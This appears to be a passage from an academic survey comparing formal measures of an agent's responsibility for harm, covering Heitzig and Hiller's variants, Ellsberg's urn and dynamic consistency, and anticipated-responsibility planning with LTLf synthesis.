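Heitzig and Hiller score an agent's responsibility for each choice and add up the scores. A planner compares whole strategies, mainly by how likely each one makes the harm. The two methods give the same result in some game trees, but in others an agent can keep its total score low with a strategy that is more dangerous than necessary.

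### When the scores add up to the probability of harm

Consider a single agent who always knows where in the tree she is, and who faces chance but no ambiguity. Let m(v) be the lowest probability of ε that she can still attain from node v. For the same reasons as in the passer-by's case, all four variants give an action a the score m(c(v, a)) − m(v). Heitzig and Hiller do not state the following identity, but it follows from their definitions. For every strategy σ,

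expected backward responsibility under σ = ℓ(ε | v₀, σ) − m(v₀),

where v₀ is the start of the tree. On average, the agent's total is her strategy's probability of harm minus the part that she could not have removed.

To prove this, we follow m along one path from v₀ to an outcome. At the outcome, m is 1 if the harm has happened and 0 if it has not, so its average there over all paths is ℓ(ε | v₀, σ). The changes in m along the path add up to its final value minus m(v₀), because the values in between cancel. At a decision node, m rises by exactly the score of the chosen action. At a chance node, the average change in m is zero, because the agent sees the result and can respond to each branch separately, which makes m before the chance event the weighted average of its values afterwards. The changes due to chance therefore cancel when we average over all paths, and the average total of the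 scores is ℓ(ε | v₀, σ) − m(v₀).

The passer-by example is consistent with this. Her average total responsibility is 0 if she goes in at once, 0.3 if she hesitates and then helps, and 1 if she hesitates and then walks on, which matches the stranger's probability of dying in each case. If even an immediate rescue failed with probability 0.1, the average for hesitating and then helping would drop to 0.2, because no strategy could have removed that 0.1 risk of death.

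Since m(v₀) is the same for every strategy, minimising expected responsibility is the same as minimising the probability of harm. The agent can find a strategy with an average score of 0 without comparing whole strategies, by always taking an action that leaves m unchanged. Because scores are never negative, such a strategy scores 0 on every path it can take. The identity also holds for a group whose members share everything they know, because Heitzig and Hiller treat a group as a single agent.

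One argument for tolerating totals above 1 is that the plain sum ranks strategies by how dangerous they are, while the modified product that Hiller and colleagues prefer sometimes doesn't. Under the modified product, "hesitate, then walk on" scores 0.3 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.79. Suppose the passer-by could also throw a rope and leave, in which case the stranger drowns with probability 0.8. Throwing the rope scores 0.8, so the modified product rates it slightly worse than hesitating and then walking on, which is certain to let the stranger die. Both methods still pick the same best strategy, but the ranking of the others matters when an agent has something to gain from a risky one.

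### The same result in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from rewards, use a more general version of this identity, known as the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave one of the first statements of it. They define the advantage of an action, relative to a reference strategy τ, as the value of taking that action once and then following τ, minus the value of following τ from the start. The lemma concerns an agent that follows some other strategy σ. In a process that ends after finitely many steps, it says

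V_σ(v₀) − V_τ(v₀) = expected sum, under σ, of the advantages relative to τ,

where V is the expected reward. Kakade and Langford prove it for endless processes in which later rewards count for less, by adding and subtracting the value of τ at every step. The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* set the finite version as an exercise, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a form of it with a telescoping sum.

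To get the identity for responsibility, let the reward be −1 if the harm happens and 0 otherwise, and let τ be the best strategy. The value of τ at a node v is then −m(v), and an action's advantage is the negative of its score. Backward responsibility is the sum of the agent's disadvantages relative to τ.

The reference strategy doesn't have to be the best one, which helps explain why the choice of baseline matters so much. Vallentyne's baseline, the probability of harm just before the choice, amounts to using σ as its own reference, so the expected sum of the changes is always zero. If the passer-by has a 90% disposition to hesitate, hesitating raises the probability of harm by 0.03 and going in lowers it by 0.27, so the expected change is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.27 = 0. Vallentyne meant his baseline for judging what people have done. A planner couldn't compare strategies by adding up changes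 from it, because even a reckless strategy would average zero.

### A revolver with one bullet

The proof relies on the agent seeing the outcomes of chance events. Suppose someone has a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and can either fire it once at a prisoner or refuse. If she decides first and an assistant then spins the cylinder, firing raises the lowest attainable probability of death from 0 to 1/6, and all four variants give her a score of 1/6.

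Now suppose the assistant spins the cylinder before she decides, and she cannot see where it stops. The prisoner's risk is still 1/6, and she knows exactly what she knew before. But the tree now begins with the chance node, which leads to two decision nodes in the same information set, one where the bullet is in line and one where it is not.

- Variant 2 uses the worst node in the information set. Refusing keeps the worst case at 0 and firing raises it to 1, so firing scores 1.
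- Variant 3 treats each node in the information set as part of a separate scenario. If the bullet is in line, firing raises the probability of death from 0 to 1, so the maximum shortfall is 1.
- Variant 4 also gives 1, because refusing has a shortfall of 0.
- Variant 1 uses the node where the shooter really is. She scores 1 if the bullet is in line and 0 if it is not, which averages 1/6.

Heitzig and Hiller assume that agents know the tree, including its probabilities, so the shooter knows that her risk of killing the prisoner is 1/6. Variants 2 to 4 don't use this knowledge and treat the result of an unseen chance event as ambiguity once the event has occurred. Heitzig and Hiller's timing condition allows this because it covers only the timing of ambiguity. A modeller who accepts the condition may therefore still get different answers by changing when a chance event occurs.

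Many people would hold anyone who fires at a prisoner fully responsible. That may support a score of 1 here, but it would equally support a score of 1 when the assistant spins the cylinder afterwards. The difference between the scores is harder to defend in a medical case. Suppose a drug kills one patient in a thousand, and the patient could safely do without it. Prescribing it scores 0.001 if death results from a random reaction after the patient takes it, but 1 under variants 2 to 4 if death results from a gene that the patient already carries and nobody can test for. The doctor has the same reason for caution in both cases.

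The difference can also lead an agent to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose a captor forces her to use either the revolver or a device that kills the prisoner with probability 0.4. If the assistant spins the cylinder after she decides, every variant favours the revolver. If he spins it beforehand, the revolver's probability of killing the prisoner is 0.6 higher than the device's when the bullet is in line and 0.4 lower when it is not. The maximum shortfall is then 0.6 for the revolver and 0.4 for the device, so variants 3 and 4 favour the device. Variant 2 does too, because the revolver's worst case is certain death. An agent who minimises her responsibility under any of these three variants therefore more than doubles the prisoner's risk of death.

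One remedy is to weight the nodes in an information set by their probabilities, given what the agent has seen. If the only uncertainty comes from chance and the agent forgets nothing, the identity holds again, with information sets in place of nodes, and firing the revolver scores 1/6 in both stories. In this example, a modeller can get the same result by modelling the unseen spin as if it came after the decision. Under ambiguity, there is no single set of weights, so the agent has to update a range of probabilities.

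### A bet on Ellsberg's urn

Someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportion. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins immediately. Otherwise, the agent learns only that it is not yellow and has to bet on red or black. The undesired event is that the agent loses.

If there are k black balls, a plan to bet on red loses with probability k/90, which could be as high as 2/3. A plan to bet on black loses only if the ball is red, so it loses with probability 1/3 whatever k is. A planner who wants the lowest worst-case probability of losing therefore chooses black. In effect, she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

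The scores depend on whether she binds herself to a colour before the draw or chooses only after learning that the ball is not yellow:

| Variant | Binding choice before the draw: red | Binding choice before the draw: black | Bet after "not yellow": red | Bet after "not yellow": black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 1/3 | 1 if she loses, 0 if she wins | 1 if she loses, 0 if she wins |
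| 2. Minimax likelihood | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Maximum shortfall | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two columns, no variant distinguishes between the bets. The ball is already red or black, and the formulas treat these as two scenarios in which one bet is sure to win and the other sure to lose, so the numbers of balls no longer matter.

In variant 2, responsibility for the strategy does not equal the sum of the responsibility for its choices. The strategy "bet on red" has a worst case 1/3 higher than necessary, but its only choice scores 0. The proof of the identity fails at the draw because the minimax likelihood rises from 1/3 to 1 when the agent hears "not yellow", and nothing guarantees that this rise and the fall after a yellow ball cancel on average. Heitzig and Hiller count only rises caused by the agent's choices, so nobody is held responsible for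 this one, although the agent could have limited the damage by sticking to black.

Variants 3 and 4 treat the bets alike even if the agent commits herself before the draw, because red is worse by 1/3 if there are 60 black balls and black is worse by 1/3 if there are none. They therefore don't share the preference of Ellsberg's respondents. However, the score that variant 3 gives a strategy triples if the agent makes the same choice after the draw instead.

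### Why the preferred bet reverses

Using the numbers of balls after the draw seems an obvious improvement. Decision theorists often represent ambiguity by a set of priors, which are probability distributions that the agent considers possible before seeing any evidence. Here, every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and black some probability b between 0 and 2/3. After "not yellow", the agent can update each prior by Bayes' rule:

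P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b)

P(black | not yellow) = b / (1/3 + b)

The first probability ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red therefore has a worst case of 2/3, and a bet on black has a worst case of 1 because the urn may contain no black balls.

| | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bet on black | 1/3 | 1 |

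The agent planned to bet on black but now prefers red. Black was safe beforehand because yellow also won, and fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, so the number of black balls did not matter. Once yellow is ruled out, the chance of winning with black depends on that number.

Preferences are dynamically consistent if an agent still wants to carry out its original plan when the time comes. This agent's preferences are inconsistent, even though it foresaw that it might hear "not yellow". If it follows its new preference, it ends up with a strategy that had an original worst case of 2/3, when it could have had one of 1/3. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes how such an agent can lose money for certain. If it doesn't foresee that its preference will reverse, it will pay a small fee for the chance to bet on black later, switch to red after the draw,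 and end up with a bet it could have had for free.

*Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi's 2009 reply, explains why every solution to the problem has a drawback. Agents who maximise expected utility are dynamically consistent, and their preferences at any point depend only on what can still happen, a property decision theorists call consequentialism. Together, the two properties imply Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on cases where both give the same result. Drawing a yellow ball is such a case, and Ellsberg's respondents violate the principle. Allowing for all their attitudes to ambiguity therefore means giving up at least one of the two properties.

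### Keeping to the plan

The simplest remedy is for the agent to commit before the draw, for example by telling an assistant to bet on black, which keeps its worst case at 1/3. If nobody can enforce the plan, the agent may still regard it as binding. Mark Machina defended a similar view in 1989 for choices with known probabilities. He described consequentialism as snipping off the part of the decision tree that lies behind the agent, and argued that people whose preferences depend on the whole tree should not do this.

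Hanany and Klibanoff apply the idea to ambiguity in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* and other papers. Their agents update their priors in a way that supports the original plan. In the urn example, the agent drops every prior with fewer than 15 black balls. The worst remaining case for black is then 15 black balls and 30 red ones, where a bet on black loses with probability 2/3 after "not yellow". A bet on red has the same worst-case probability of losing, so the agent no longer has a reason to switch.

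Suppose a second person, also trying to keep her responsibility low, arrives after the draw, hears "not yellow" and bets on red. She has chosen the bet with the lower worst-case responsibility. But if the original planner makes the same bet with the same information, the planner has abandoned a safer plan. An observer who judges whole strategies has to treat the two differently, and so needs to know what each was planning and what would have happened if the ball had been yellow.

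Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that no rational person would let a past fee or an impossible outcome affect a bet. In their example, a winning bet pays 10, yellow pays nothing, and the agent can pay a fee beforehand to make yellow pay 10 too. An agent that keeps to its plan pays the fee and then bets on black if the fee is below 10/3, but doesn't pay and bets on red if it is above 10/3. The agent bets after the fee is settled and yellow has been ruled out, so nothing relevant differs between the two cases. Siniscalchi replies that such dependence on the plan is the whole point of this approach, but he doesn't like it either. In his own example, with the colours changed to match this urn, there are at most 30 black balls. If yellow wins and the agent plans to bet on black, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps only the prior with exactly 30 black balls. If yellow loses, it keeps all the priors.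 The agent learns the same fact about the same urn in both cases, but acts as if it knew the proportions only when yellow wins.

### Planning around the reversal

Siniscalchi prefers consistent planning, an idea that goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. The agent accepts that its preferences will change, predicts what it will do later, and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow. If it must hear whether the ball is yellow, it knows that it will bet on red, so its worst case is 2/3. If it can bet without hearing, it will bet on black, with a worst case of 1/3, so it refuses the free information.

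Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this absurd, like a statistician choosing not to look at the data. Siniscalchi answers that the agent avoids information in order to commit itself to its plan, not because it objects to information itself. If it could bind itself, information would never make it worse off. He also describes a variation where only an agent who looks can win on both black and yellow. If the agent could keep to its plan, looking would reduce its worst case from 2/3 to 1/3. But it would switch to red, so its worst case stays at 2/3 and looking doesn't help.

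Refusing information looks suspicious in someone who may later have to answer for harm. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a version of the 1970s climate problem in which humanity can first find out whether it faces warming or an ice age. Under variant 2, choosing not to find out scores 1, because learning would have reduced the worst case from 1 to 0. In the urn example, variant 2 assumes that the agent will keep to its plan, so it gives 0 both for looking and for refusing to look. It also gives 0 for then breaking the plan. An agent with a real tendency to switch can therefore look, bet on red and bear no responsibility, while the consistent planner refuses to look in order to avoid the same danger.

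### Changing the set of priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the reversals disappear if the set of priors is rectangular. A set is rectangular if the agent can take the probability of a piece of news from one prior and the probabilities after that news from another, and the combination is still in the set. The urn's set of priors is not rectangular. Under one prior, there are no black balls and "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. Under another, there are 60 black balls and a ball that is not yellow is red with probability 1/3. Combining these gives red a probability of 1/9, but everyone knows that it is 1/3.

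A planner could add all such combinations to the set. The probability of red would then range from 1/9 to 1, and a bet on black would have a worst case of 1 from the start, compared with 2/3 for red. The agent would plan to bet on red and later do so. It could also plan one step at a time without ever regretting it. But it would be ignoring the one number it knows for certain, and its strategy would have an actual worst case of 2/3 when another strategy had a worst case of 1/3. Whether this problem arises depends on what the agent learns. If it first hears whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, so the agent doesn't need to add anything. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also handle other kinds of news.

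They conclude that Ellsberg's respondents made a mistake. They argue that people are right to be wary of unknown odds when an opponent can manipulate them, but wrongly carry this habit over to an urn that nobody is manipulating. A planner who accepts this can adopt a single prior, such as 30 balls of each colour. Both bets then lose with probability 1/3, and with the weighted information sets, expected responsibility again equals the avoidable probability of harm. But she would have to convince whoever judges her afterwards that this prior was justified, and Heitzig and Hiller think she often cannot.

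Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude minimax regret from their criticism, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to variants 3 and 4. Updating the priors causes a milder problem for them. Before the draw, the two bets have the same maximum shortfall of 1/3. After "not yellow", the maximum is still 1/3 for red but 1 for black, so an agent that was free to plan either bet now has a strong reason to choose red.

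## How does an agent plan when it anticipates being held responsible?

Parker, Grandi and Lorini's 2023 model is for agents who know what others can do but don't have even a range of probabilities for what they will do. A driver approaching a junction, for example, may know every move the other cars can make but have no idea which ones they will make. Agents in the model look for a plan under which no possible course of events would make them responsible for the harm, rather than calculating how much responsibility they will bear on average.

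In the model of Parker and colleagues, several agents act simultaneously in a series of steps. Every agent knows what each action does, but it doesn't know the others' plans and may be unsure about the starting situation. A plan is a fixed list of actions, one for each step, so unlike a strategy it can't respond to what the agent sees along the way. A scenario is a starting situation and a plan for each of the other agents. The model has no chance events, so a scenario and the agent's own plan determine everything that happens.

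The running example has two self-driving cars at a junction. In the two-step version, each car can move or wait at each step. Car 1 doesn't know whether car 2 has already crossed. If it has, car 1 can cross safely. If neither car has crossed and both move at the same step, they collide and neither can go any further.

### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Parker and colleagues define three ways in which an agent can be responsible for an outcome that has occurred:

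- It is actively responsible if its own actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable.
- It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently, assuming the same starting situation and the same actions by everyone else.
- It is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions together guaranteed the outcome, while the actions of the group's other members alone did not.

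Suppose neither car has crossed yet and both move at both steps, so they collide at the first step. Car 1 is not actively responsible for the collision, because car 2 could have waited. Car 1 is passively responsible, because it could have waited for one step and then crossed behind car 2. It is also contributively responsible, because the two cars' moves together guaranteed a collision, but car 2's moves alone did not. If both cars instead wait at both steps, car 1 is actively responsible for its failure to cross, because it would not have crossed whatever car 2 did.

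Passive and contributive responsibility can differ when more agents take part than the harm requires. In another of Parker and colleagues' examples, three agents push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. None is actively responsible, and none is passively responsible either, because the car would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed. But each is contributively responsible, since any two guarantee the fall and one alone does not. Parker and colleagues base this notion on Braham and van Hees's test for causal contribution.

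Contributive responsibility has no voids, even for individuals. To prove this, Parker and colleagues start with the group of all agents, whose actions together guarantee the outcome, and remove the agents one at a time. An avoidable outcome is no longer guaranteed once every agent has been removed, so removing one of them must have ended the guarantee. That agent is contributively responsible.

All these definitions are causal and do not depend on what the agent knew. Parker and colleagues also define "agentive" versions that do. An agent is agentively active responsible if it is actively responsible and its actions would have guaranteed the outcome in every starting situation it considered possible. Suppose car 1 moves after car 2 has already crossed. Car 1 is causally active responsible for getting across, but not agentively, because it considered a collision possible. The agentive versions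 of passive and contributive responsibility add only the requirement that the agent considered the outcome possible. In this model it always did, because it knows what every action does and never rules out the true starting situation, so these versions are the same as the causal ones.

### From hindsight to foresight

An agent anticipates any of these kinds of responsibility if it would bear it in at least one possible scenario. Car 1 anticipates passive responsibility for a collision under every plan that includes a move, because car 2 might move at the same step. Car 1 can avoid this only by waiting at both steps, but then it anticipates active responsibility for not crossing.

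The car anticipates backward-looking responsibility, which is a later judgment of its conduct, rather than a duty. The definitions don't imply that the car ought to avoid collisions or that a collision is worse than a delay.

In hindsight, contributive responsibility is broader than passive responsibility, but an agent anticipates one exactly when it anticipates the other. Suppose an agent foresees a scenario in which a group's actions guarantee the harm, but only when the agent's own actions are included. Without them, the other members' actions would leave some way for the harm not to happen. If everyone else acts in that way while the agent keeps to its plan, the harm still occurs, because the whole group's actions guarantee it. But the agent could have prevented it by acting differently, so it is passively responsible in this second scenario. In the cliff example, each agent can foresee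 that only one of the others might push, and its own push would then decide whether the car falls.

Parker and colleagues also prove that an agent always has a plan under which it doesn't anticipate agentive active responsibility for a given harm. If all its plans made the harm certain, the harm would be inevitable and nobody would be responsible for it. They suggest that this result could help designers build provably safe planning agents. But the guarantee is weak. Even if car 1 plans to move at both steps, it doesn't anticipate active responsibility for a collision, because car 2 might wait.

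Avoiding anticipated passive responsibility is more demanding. If an agent has at least one plan that guarantees the harm won't occur, the plans that avoid passive responsibility for it are exactly those with that guarantee. If the agent has no such plan, it may still avoid passive responsibility with a plan under which it could never have prevented the harm by acting differently.

### Preventing harm without communicating

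Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent follows a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for a certain harm, the harm doesn't happen unless it was inevitable. This holds even if the agents don't communicate and none of them could prevent the harm alone. For example, at a junction with three cars, no driver can stop the other two from colliding, but if each avoids anticipated responsibility by waiting, nobody collides.

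The proof combines the previous results. If an avoidable harm happened, at least one agent would be contributively responsible for it. That agent would have anticipated contributive responsibility under its plan, and therefore passive responsibility too, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem requires all the agents to avoid responsibility for the same harm, so each must have a plan that does so. The two vehicles that meet on a two-lane road have no such plans, because whichever side a vehicle picks could lead to a crash that the other side would have prevented. The theorem therefore doesn't help them, although they need coordination more than the cars at the junction do. It does apply to the cars at the junction, but they stay safe only because none of them ever enters it.

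Deciding whether an agent is passively responsible for an outcome is NP-complete. A computer can quickly simulate one alternative plan to see whether it would have prevented the outcome, but there may be very many alternatives. Deciding whether an agent anticipates passive responsibility is also NP-complete. Contributive responsibility may be easier to anticipate than to determine after the event. After the event, the algorithm has to find a suitable group of agents and then check everything the other agents could have done. Parker and colleagues place this problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. Before the event, checking passive responsibility is enough, so the problem is NP-complete.

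These results are about judging a given plan. Finding a plan free of anticipated passive responsibility looks harder, because the agent must also rule out every scenario in which someone could accuse it. Parker and colleagues leave the complexity of this search open, but they outline how existing planning software could check a plan. The user describes two copies of the world in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and requires the other agents to act the same way in both. The software then looks for a scenario in which the agent's plan leads to the harm in one copy while a different plan avoids it in the other. Parker and colleagues left a full implementation for later work.

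### Four ways to compare plans

When an agent cannot avoid all responsibility, it needs a way to compare plans. Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, give their agents a shared list of values in order of priority. One course of events is better than another if it satisfies more values at the highest priority level where the numbers differ. The agent can then use four criteria:

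- The optimistic criterion compares the best outcomes that the plans could lead to.
- The pessimistic criterion compares the worst ones.
- The criterion of passive blameworthiness looks at which values might end up violated although the agent could have prevented it.
- The criterion of active blameworthiness looks at which values the agent's own actions would be certain to violate.

For the last two, Grandi and colleagues define which values an agent would be blameworthy for violating, but they do not give a complete ranking of plans. An agent with one relevant value can prefer plans that would not make it blameworthy for violating that value.

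The criteria disagree in two of the examples. In the first, several agents share a bin that one of them has to empty, and each can either empty it or do nothing. In the second, a childcare robot can take a toy from a child or leave it, and one of its values is that nobody takes toys from anyone else.

| Criterion | Empty the bin or do nothing? | Take the toy or leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No preference | Leave it |
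| Pessimistic | Empty it | No preference |
| Passive blameworthiness | Empty it | Leave it |
| Active blameworthiness | No preference | Leave it |

The optimist is indifferent about emptying the bin because somebody else might do it, and the pessimist is indifferent about the toy because, whatever the robot does, one child might block its moves while the other snatches toys. Grandi and colleagues prove more generally that optimistic comparison can't rank one plan above another if every plan could lead to a best possible outcome, and that pessimistic comparison can't do so if every plan could lead to a worst possible one. Active blameworthiness doesn't distinguish between emptying the bin and doing nothing, because an agent that does nothing hasn't guaranteed that the bin stays full.

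Passive blameworthiness gives the sensible answer in both examples, but it can also fail to separate an agent's options. Each vehicle on the two-lane road may be passively blameworthy for a crash whichever side it chooses. All these comparisons are also hard to compute. Optimistic comparison, pessimistic comparison, and checking for either kind of blameworthiness are all PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input.

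### Several values at once

An agent with several values could simply list every failure it might be responsible for and pick the plan with the shortest list. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, show why this is a mistake. Their example is a cleaning robot called Anna, which has five equally important jobs, and a customer called Ben, who may get in the way. The table shows which jobs get done under three of Anna's strategies and three of Ben's:

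| | Ben's first strategy | Ben's second strategy | Ben's third strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Strategy B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Strategy C | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Strategy A always gets four jobs done and strategy B only three, but A looks worse if we pool the failures from all three columns. Under A, Anna might be responsible for leaving out job 5, job 4 or job 3, because in each case strategy C would have got the missing job done. Under B, she might be responsible only for leaving out jobs 4 and 5. The pooled list therefore has three failures for A and two for B, although Anna never leaves out more than one job under A.

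Parker and colleagues therefore compare complete outcomes within one scenario at a time. If Ben follows his third strategy, an accuser could say that Anna should have used B instead of A and done job 3. But she would then have missed jobs 4 and 5, so A still gets more jobs done overall. If Anna uses B, an accuser can point out in every column that A would have got one more job done overall.

The anticipated responsibility for a strategy is the worst such difference across all scenarios and all alternatives. A strategy is responsibility-minimising if no other strategy has a lower anticipated responsibility. Strategy A is responsibility-minimising here because no alternative does better in any scenario. Parker and colleagues use the worst difference rather than the best because all strategies would look equally blameless with a customer who blocks every job.

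Parker and colleagues also allow for excuses. Suppose Anna could have done better with a different strategy. She has an excuse for not choosing it if her own strategy would have done strictly better than the alternative in some other scenario. Otherwise, her responsibility is inexcusable. They considered a stricter rule, under which the possible advantage has to be at least as large as the actual loss, but rejected it because it can lead to a cycle in which an accuser can say that Anna should have chosen the second strategy over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third.

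A strategy minimises passive responsibility exactly when it minimises worst-case regret. This is Savage's rule applied to lists of values instead of numbers, and for a single choice it closely resembles picking the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. A strategy minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy dominates it, meaning that no other does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Parker and colleagues prove that there is always at least one strategy that meets both conditions, and recommend choosing such a strategy.

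The junction example shows why both conditions are useful. Suppose that car 2 has not crossed yet, that avoiding a collision has priority over crossing, and that car 1 can now respond to what it sees. Always waiting minimises worst-case regret, because the worst mistake it can lead to is failing to cross when the car should have. But "wait, then cross if the other car has gone" is just as safe and sometimes gets the car across, so it dominates always waiting. It is the only strategy that meets both conditions, and it is what a careful driver would do. However, if both cars follow it, each waits for the other and neither ever crosses.

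Parker and colleagues concede that minimising worst-case regret is not always best. Another undominated strategy might do much better "overall", but their model lacks the information about likelihoods needed to define that term precisely. For some applications, they would accept agents that minimise only inexcusable responsibility.

### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

In computer science, reactive synthesis is the study of how to generate a strategy automatically from a description of what it should achieve. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) shows that several notions from this field correspond to kinds of responsibility. The paper's model has one agent and an environment, which stands for everything the agent doesn't control. At each step the agent acts and the environment responds.

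They describe outcomes in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), where a trace is a record of what was true at each step. Its formulas combine ordinary logical words such as "and" and "not" with the temporal words "next" and "until". These can be used to define "eventually" and "always", and so to write outcomes such as "there is never a collision" or "the car eventually crosses". They use the same language to state what the agent may assume about the environment, for example that it will rain. A scenario is now any strategy of the environment that fits these assumptions.

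Three notions from reactive synthesis describe how good a strategy is for reaching a goal:

- A winning strategy reaches the goal in every scenario.
- A dominant strategy reaches the goal in every scenario in which some strategy would.
- A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates, in the sense of doing at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one.

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If there is a winning strategy, the dominant strategies are exactly the winning ones. If there is a dominant strategy, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. Best-effort strategies always exist, but dominant ones rarely do.

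De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish weak from strong passive responsibility. Weak passive responsibility is the notion from the junction example, now applied to strategies. For strong passive responsibility, the alternative that would have prevented the harm must also do at least as well in every other scenario. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, calls this inexcusable, because the agent cannot defend itself by saying that it didn't know what the environment would do. The correspondence is as follows:

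| Kind of responsibility for an outcome | The agent has or anticipates it exactly when its strategy is |
|---|---|
| Active | Winning for the outcome, and the outcome is avoidable |
| Weak passive | Not dominant for avoiding the outcome |
| Strong passive | Not best-effort for avoiding the outcome |

The second row follows almost directly from the definitions. If a strategy is not dominant for avoiding the harm, there is a scenario in which it leads to the harm and another strategy does not, which is what it means to anticipate weak passive responsibility. The correspondence is useful mainly because it lets us apply known facts and algorithms about these strategies to responsibility. For instance, an agent usually can't avoid anticipating weak passive responsibility, because dominant strategies are rare, but it can always avoid anticipating the strong kind, because best-effort strategies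 always exist.

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that looks after a plant. The robot can water the plant in the morning and again later, and it may also rain. If the goal is for the plant to get water at least once, watering in the morning is a winning strategy, and a robot that never waters anticipates strong passive responsibility for failure. If rain is certain, the robot isn't actively responsible for the plant getting water, even if it waters the plant, because the plant would have got water anyway.

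Now suppose the plant must get water exactly once. No strategy guarantees this, because rain may ruin any plan. A robot that waters twice anticipates strong passive responsibility, because watering twice always fails, while never watering succeeds if it rains exactly once. A robot that never waters anticipates only weak passive responsibility. If the day stays dry, watering in the morning would have succeeded, but if it rains once, the plant would have got water twice under that plan.

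So a robot that never waters the plant in a drought has an excuse, because it might have rained. The model contains no probabilities, so any possible scenario can provide an excuse, however unlikely. The health adviser could use the same excuse for choosing the riskiest of the three treatments, if it might save a patient whom the safest one would not. Strong passive responsibility covers only mistakes that the agent could have avoided without any possible disadvantage. When a best-effort agent fails, no alternative was at least as good in every scenario, but the agent may still have chosen unwisely.

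### Checking a strategy for responsibility

The algorithms of De Giacomo and colleagues use automata, simple abstract machines that read a trace step by step and accept or reject it. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. To check whether a strategy is winning, the algorithm combines three automata. One accepts the traces in which the goal fails, one accepts those the environment could produce under the assumptions, and one accepts those that fit the strategy. If all three accept the same trace, the strategy can fail and is not winning.

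The algorithm checks for weak passive responsibility by looking for two traces, one in which the agent's strategy leads to the harm and one in which a different strategy avoids it. Both have to be possible in the same scenario, so the algorithm requires the environment to act the same way in both traces until the agent's actions differ. After that, the environment may respond differently too.

For strong passive responsibility, the algorithm first sorts the situations that can arise into three classes. A situation is winning if the agent can still guarantee success, pending if success is possible but the agent can't guarantee it, and losing if success is impossible. A strategy is best-effort if it guarantees success from every winning situation it reaches and can still succeed from every pending one. The classes also help explain why dominant strategies are rare. If a dominant strategy reaches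 a pending situation on the agent's turn, every move except the one it prescribes must lead to a losing situation.

How hard the problem is depends on which part of the input grows. In the size of the formula for the outcome, it is PSPACE-complete for active and weak passive responsibility and 2EXPTIME-complete for strong passive responsibility. 2EXPTIME-complete means that the time needed can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For all three kinds of responsibility, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the assumptions about the environment, but polynomial in the size of the strategy.

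The same algorithms can assign passive responsibility after the event. An observer then knows what the environment did, but not how it would have responded to different actions. The algorithm therefore assumes that the environment responds as it actually did for as long as the agent's actions match the record, and runs the check again. It assigns responsibility if the agent could have prevented the harm in at least one scenario that fits the record. This favours the accuser, because even an unlikely scenario is enough.

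These are worst-case complexities, and typical problems may be much easier. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) points out that LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, yet existing programs for it scale well in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues report no experiments with their algorithms, so it is unclear how large a planning problem the algorithms could handle.

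### When no strategy wins

De Giacomo and colleagues advise an agent always to choose a best-effort strategy for avoiding the harm. The agent then never anticipates strong passive responsibility. If any strategy would also free it from weak passive responsibility, a best-effort strategy does too, and if any strategy can guarantee that the harm won't happen, a best-effort strategy guarantees it. The agent therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of these cases it is in. Whenever it can guarantee avoiding the harm, it should do so, even if this became possible only because of what the environment happened to do. Until then, it should keep that outcome possible.

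This advice often leaves several strategies to choose from, as with the plant that needs water exactly once. It also depends on the goal. If car 1's only goal is to cross and car 2 has not moved at the first step, a best-effort strategy requires car 1 to move at the last step, because waiting would certainly fail. If its only goal is to avoid a collision, car 1 has to wait. An agent that cares about both goals has to rank them before it can use the advice, as in the model with several values.

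When an agent cannot guarantee all of its goals, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) looks for a strategy that guarantees as many as possible, rather than relying on the environment's cooperation. A designer may prefer a strategy that is certain to achieve four out of five goals to one that could achieve all five but guarantees none. The user can also give more important goals more weight. In one version, the agent also uses what it observes the environment doing, and this version never does worse than the basic one.

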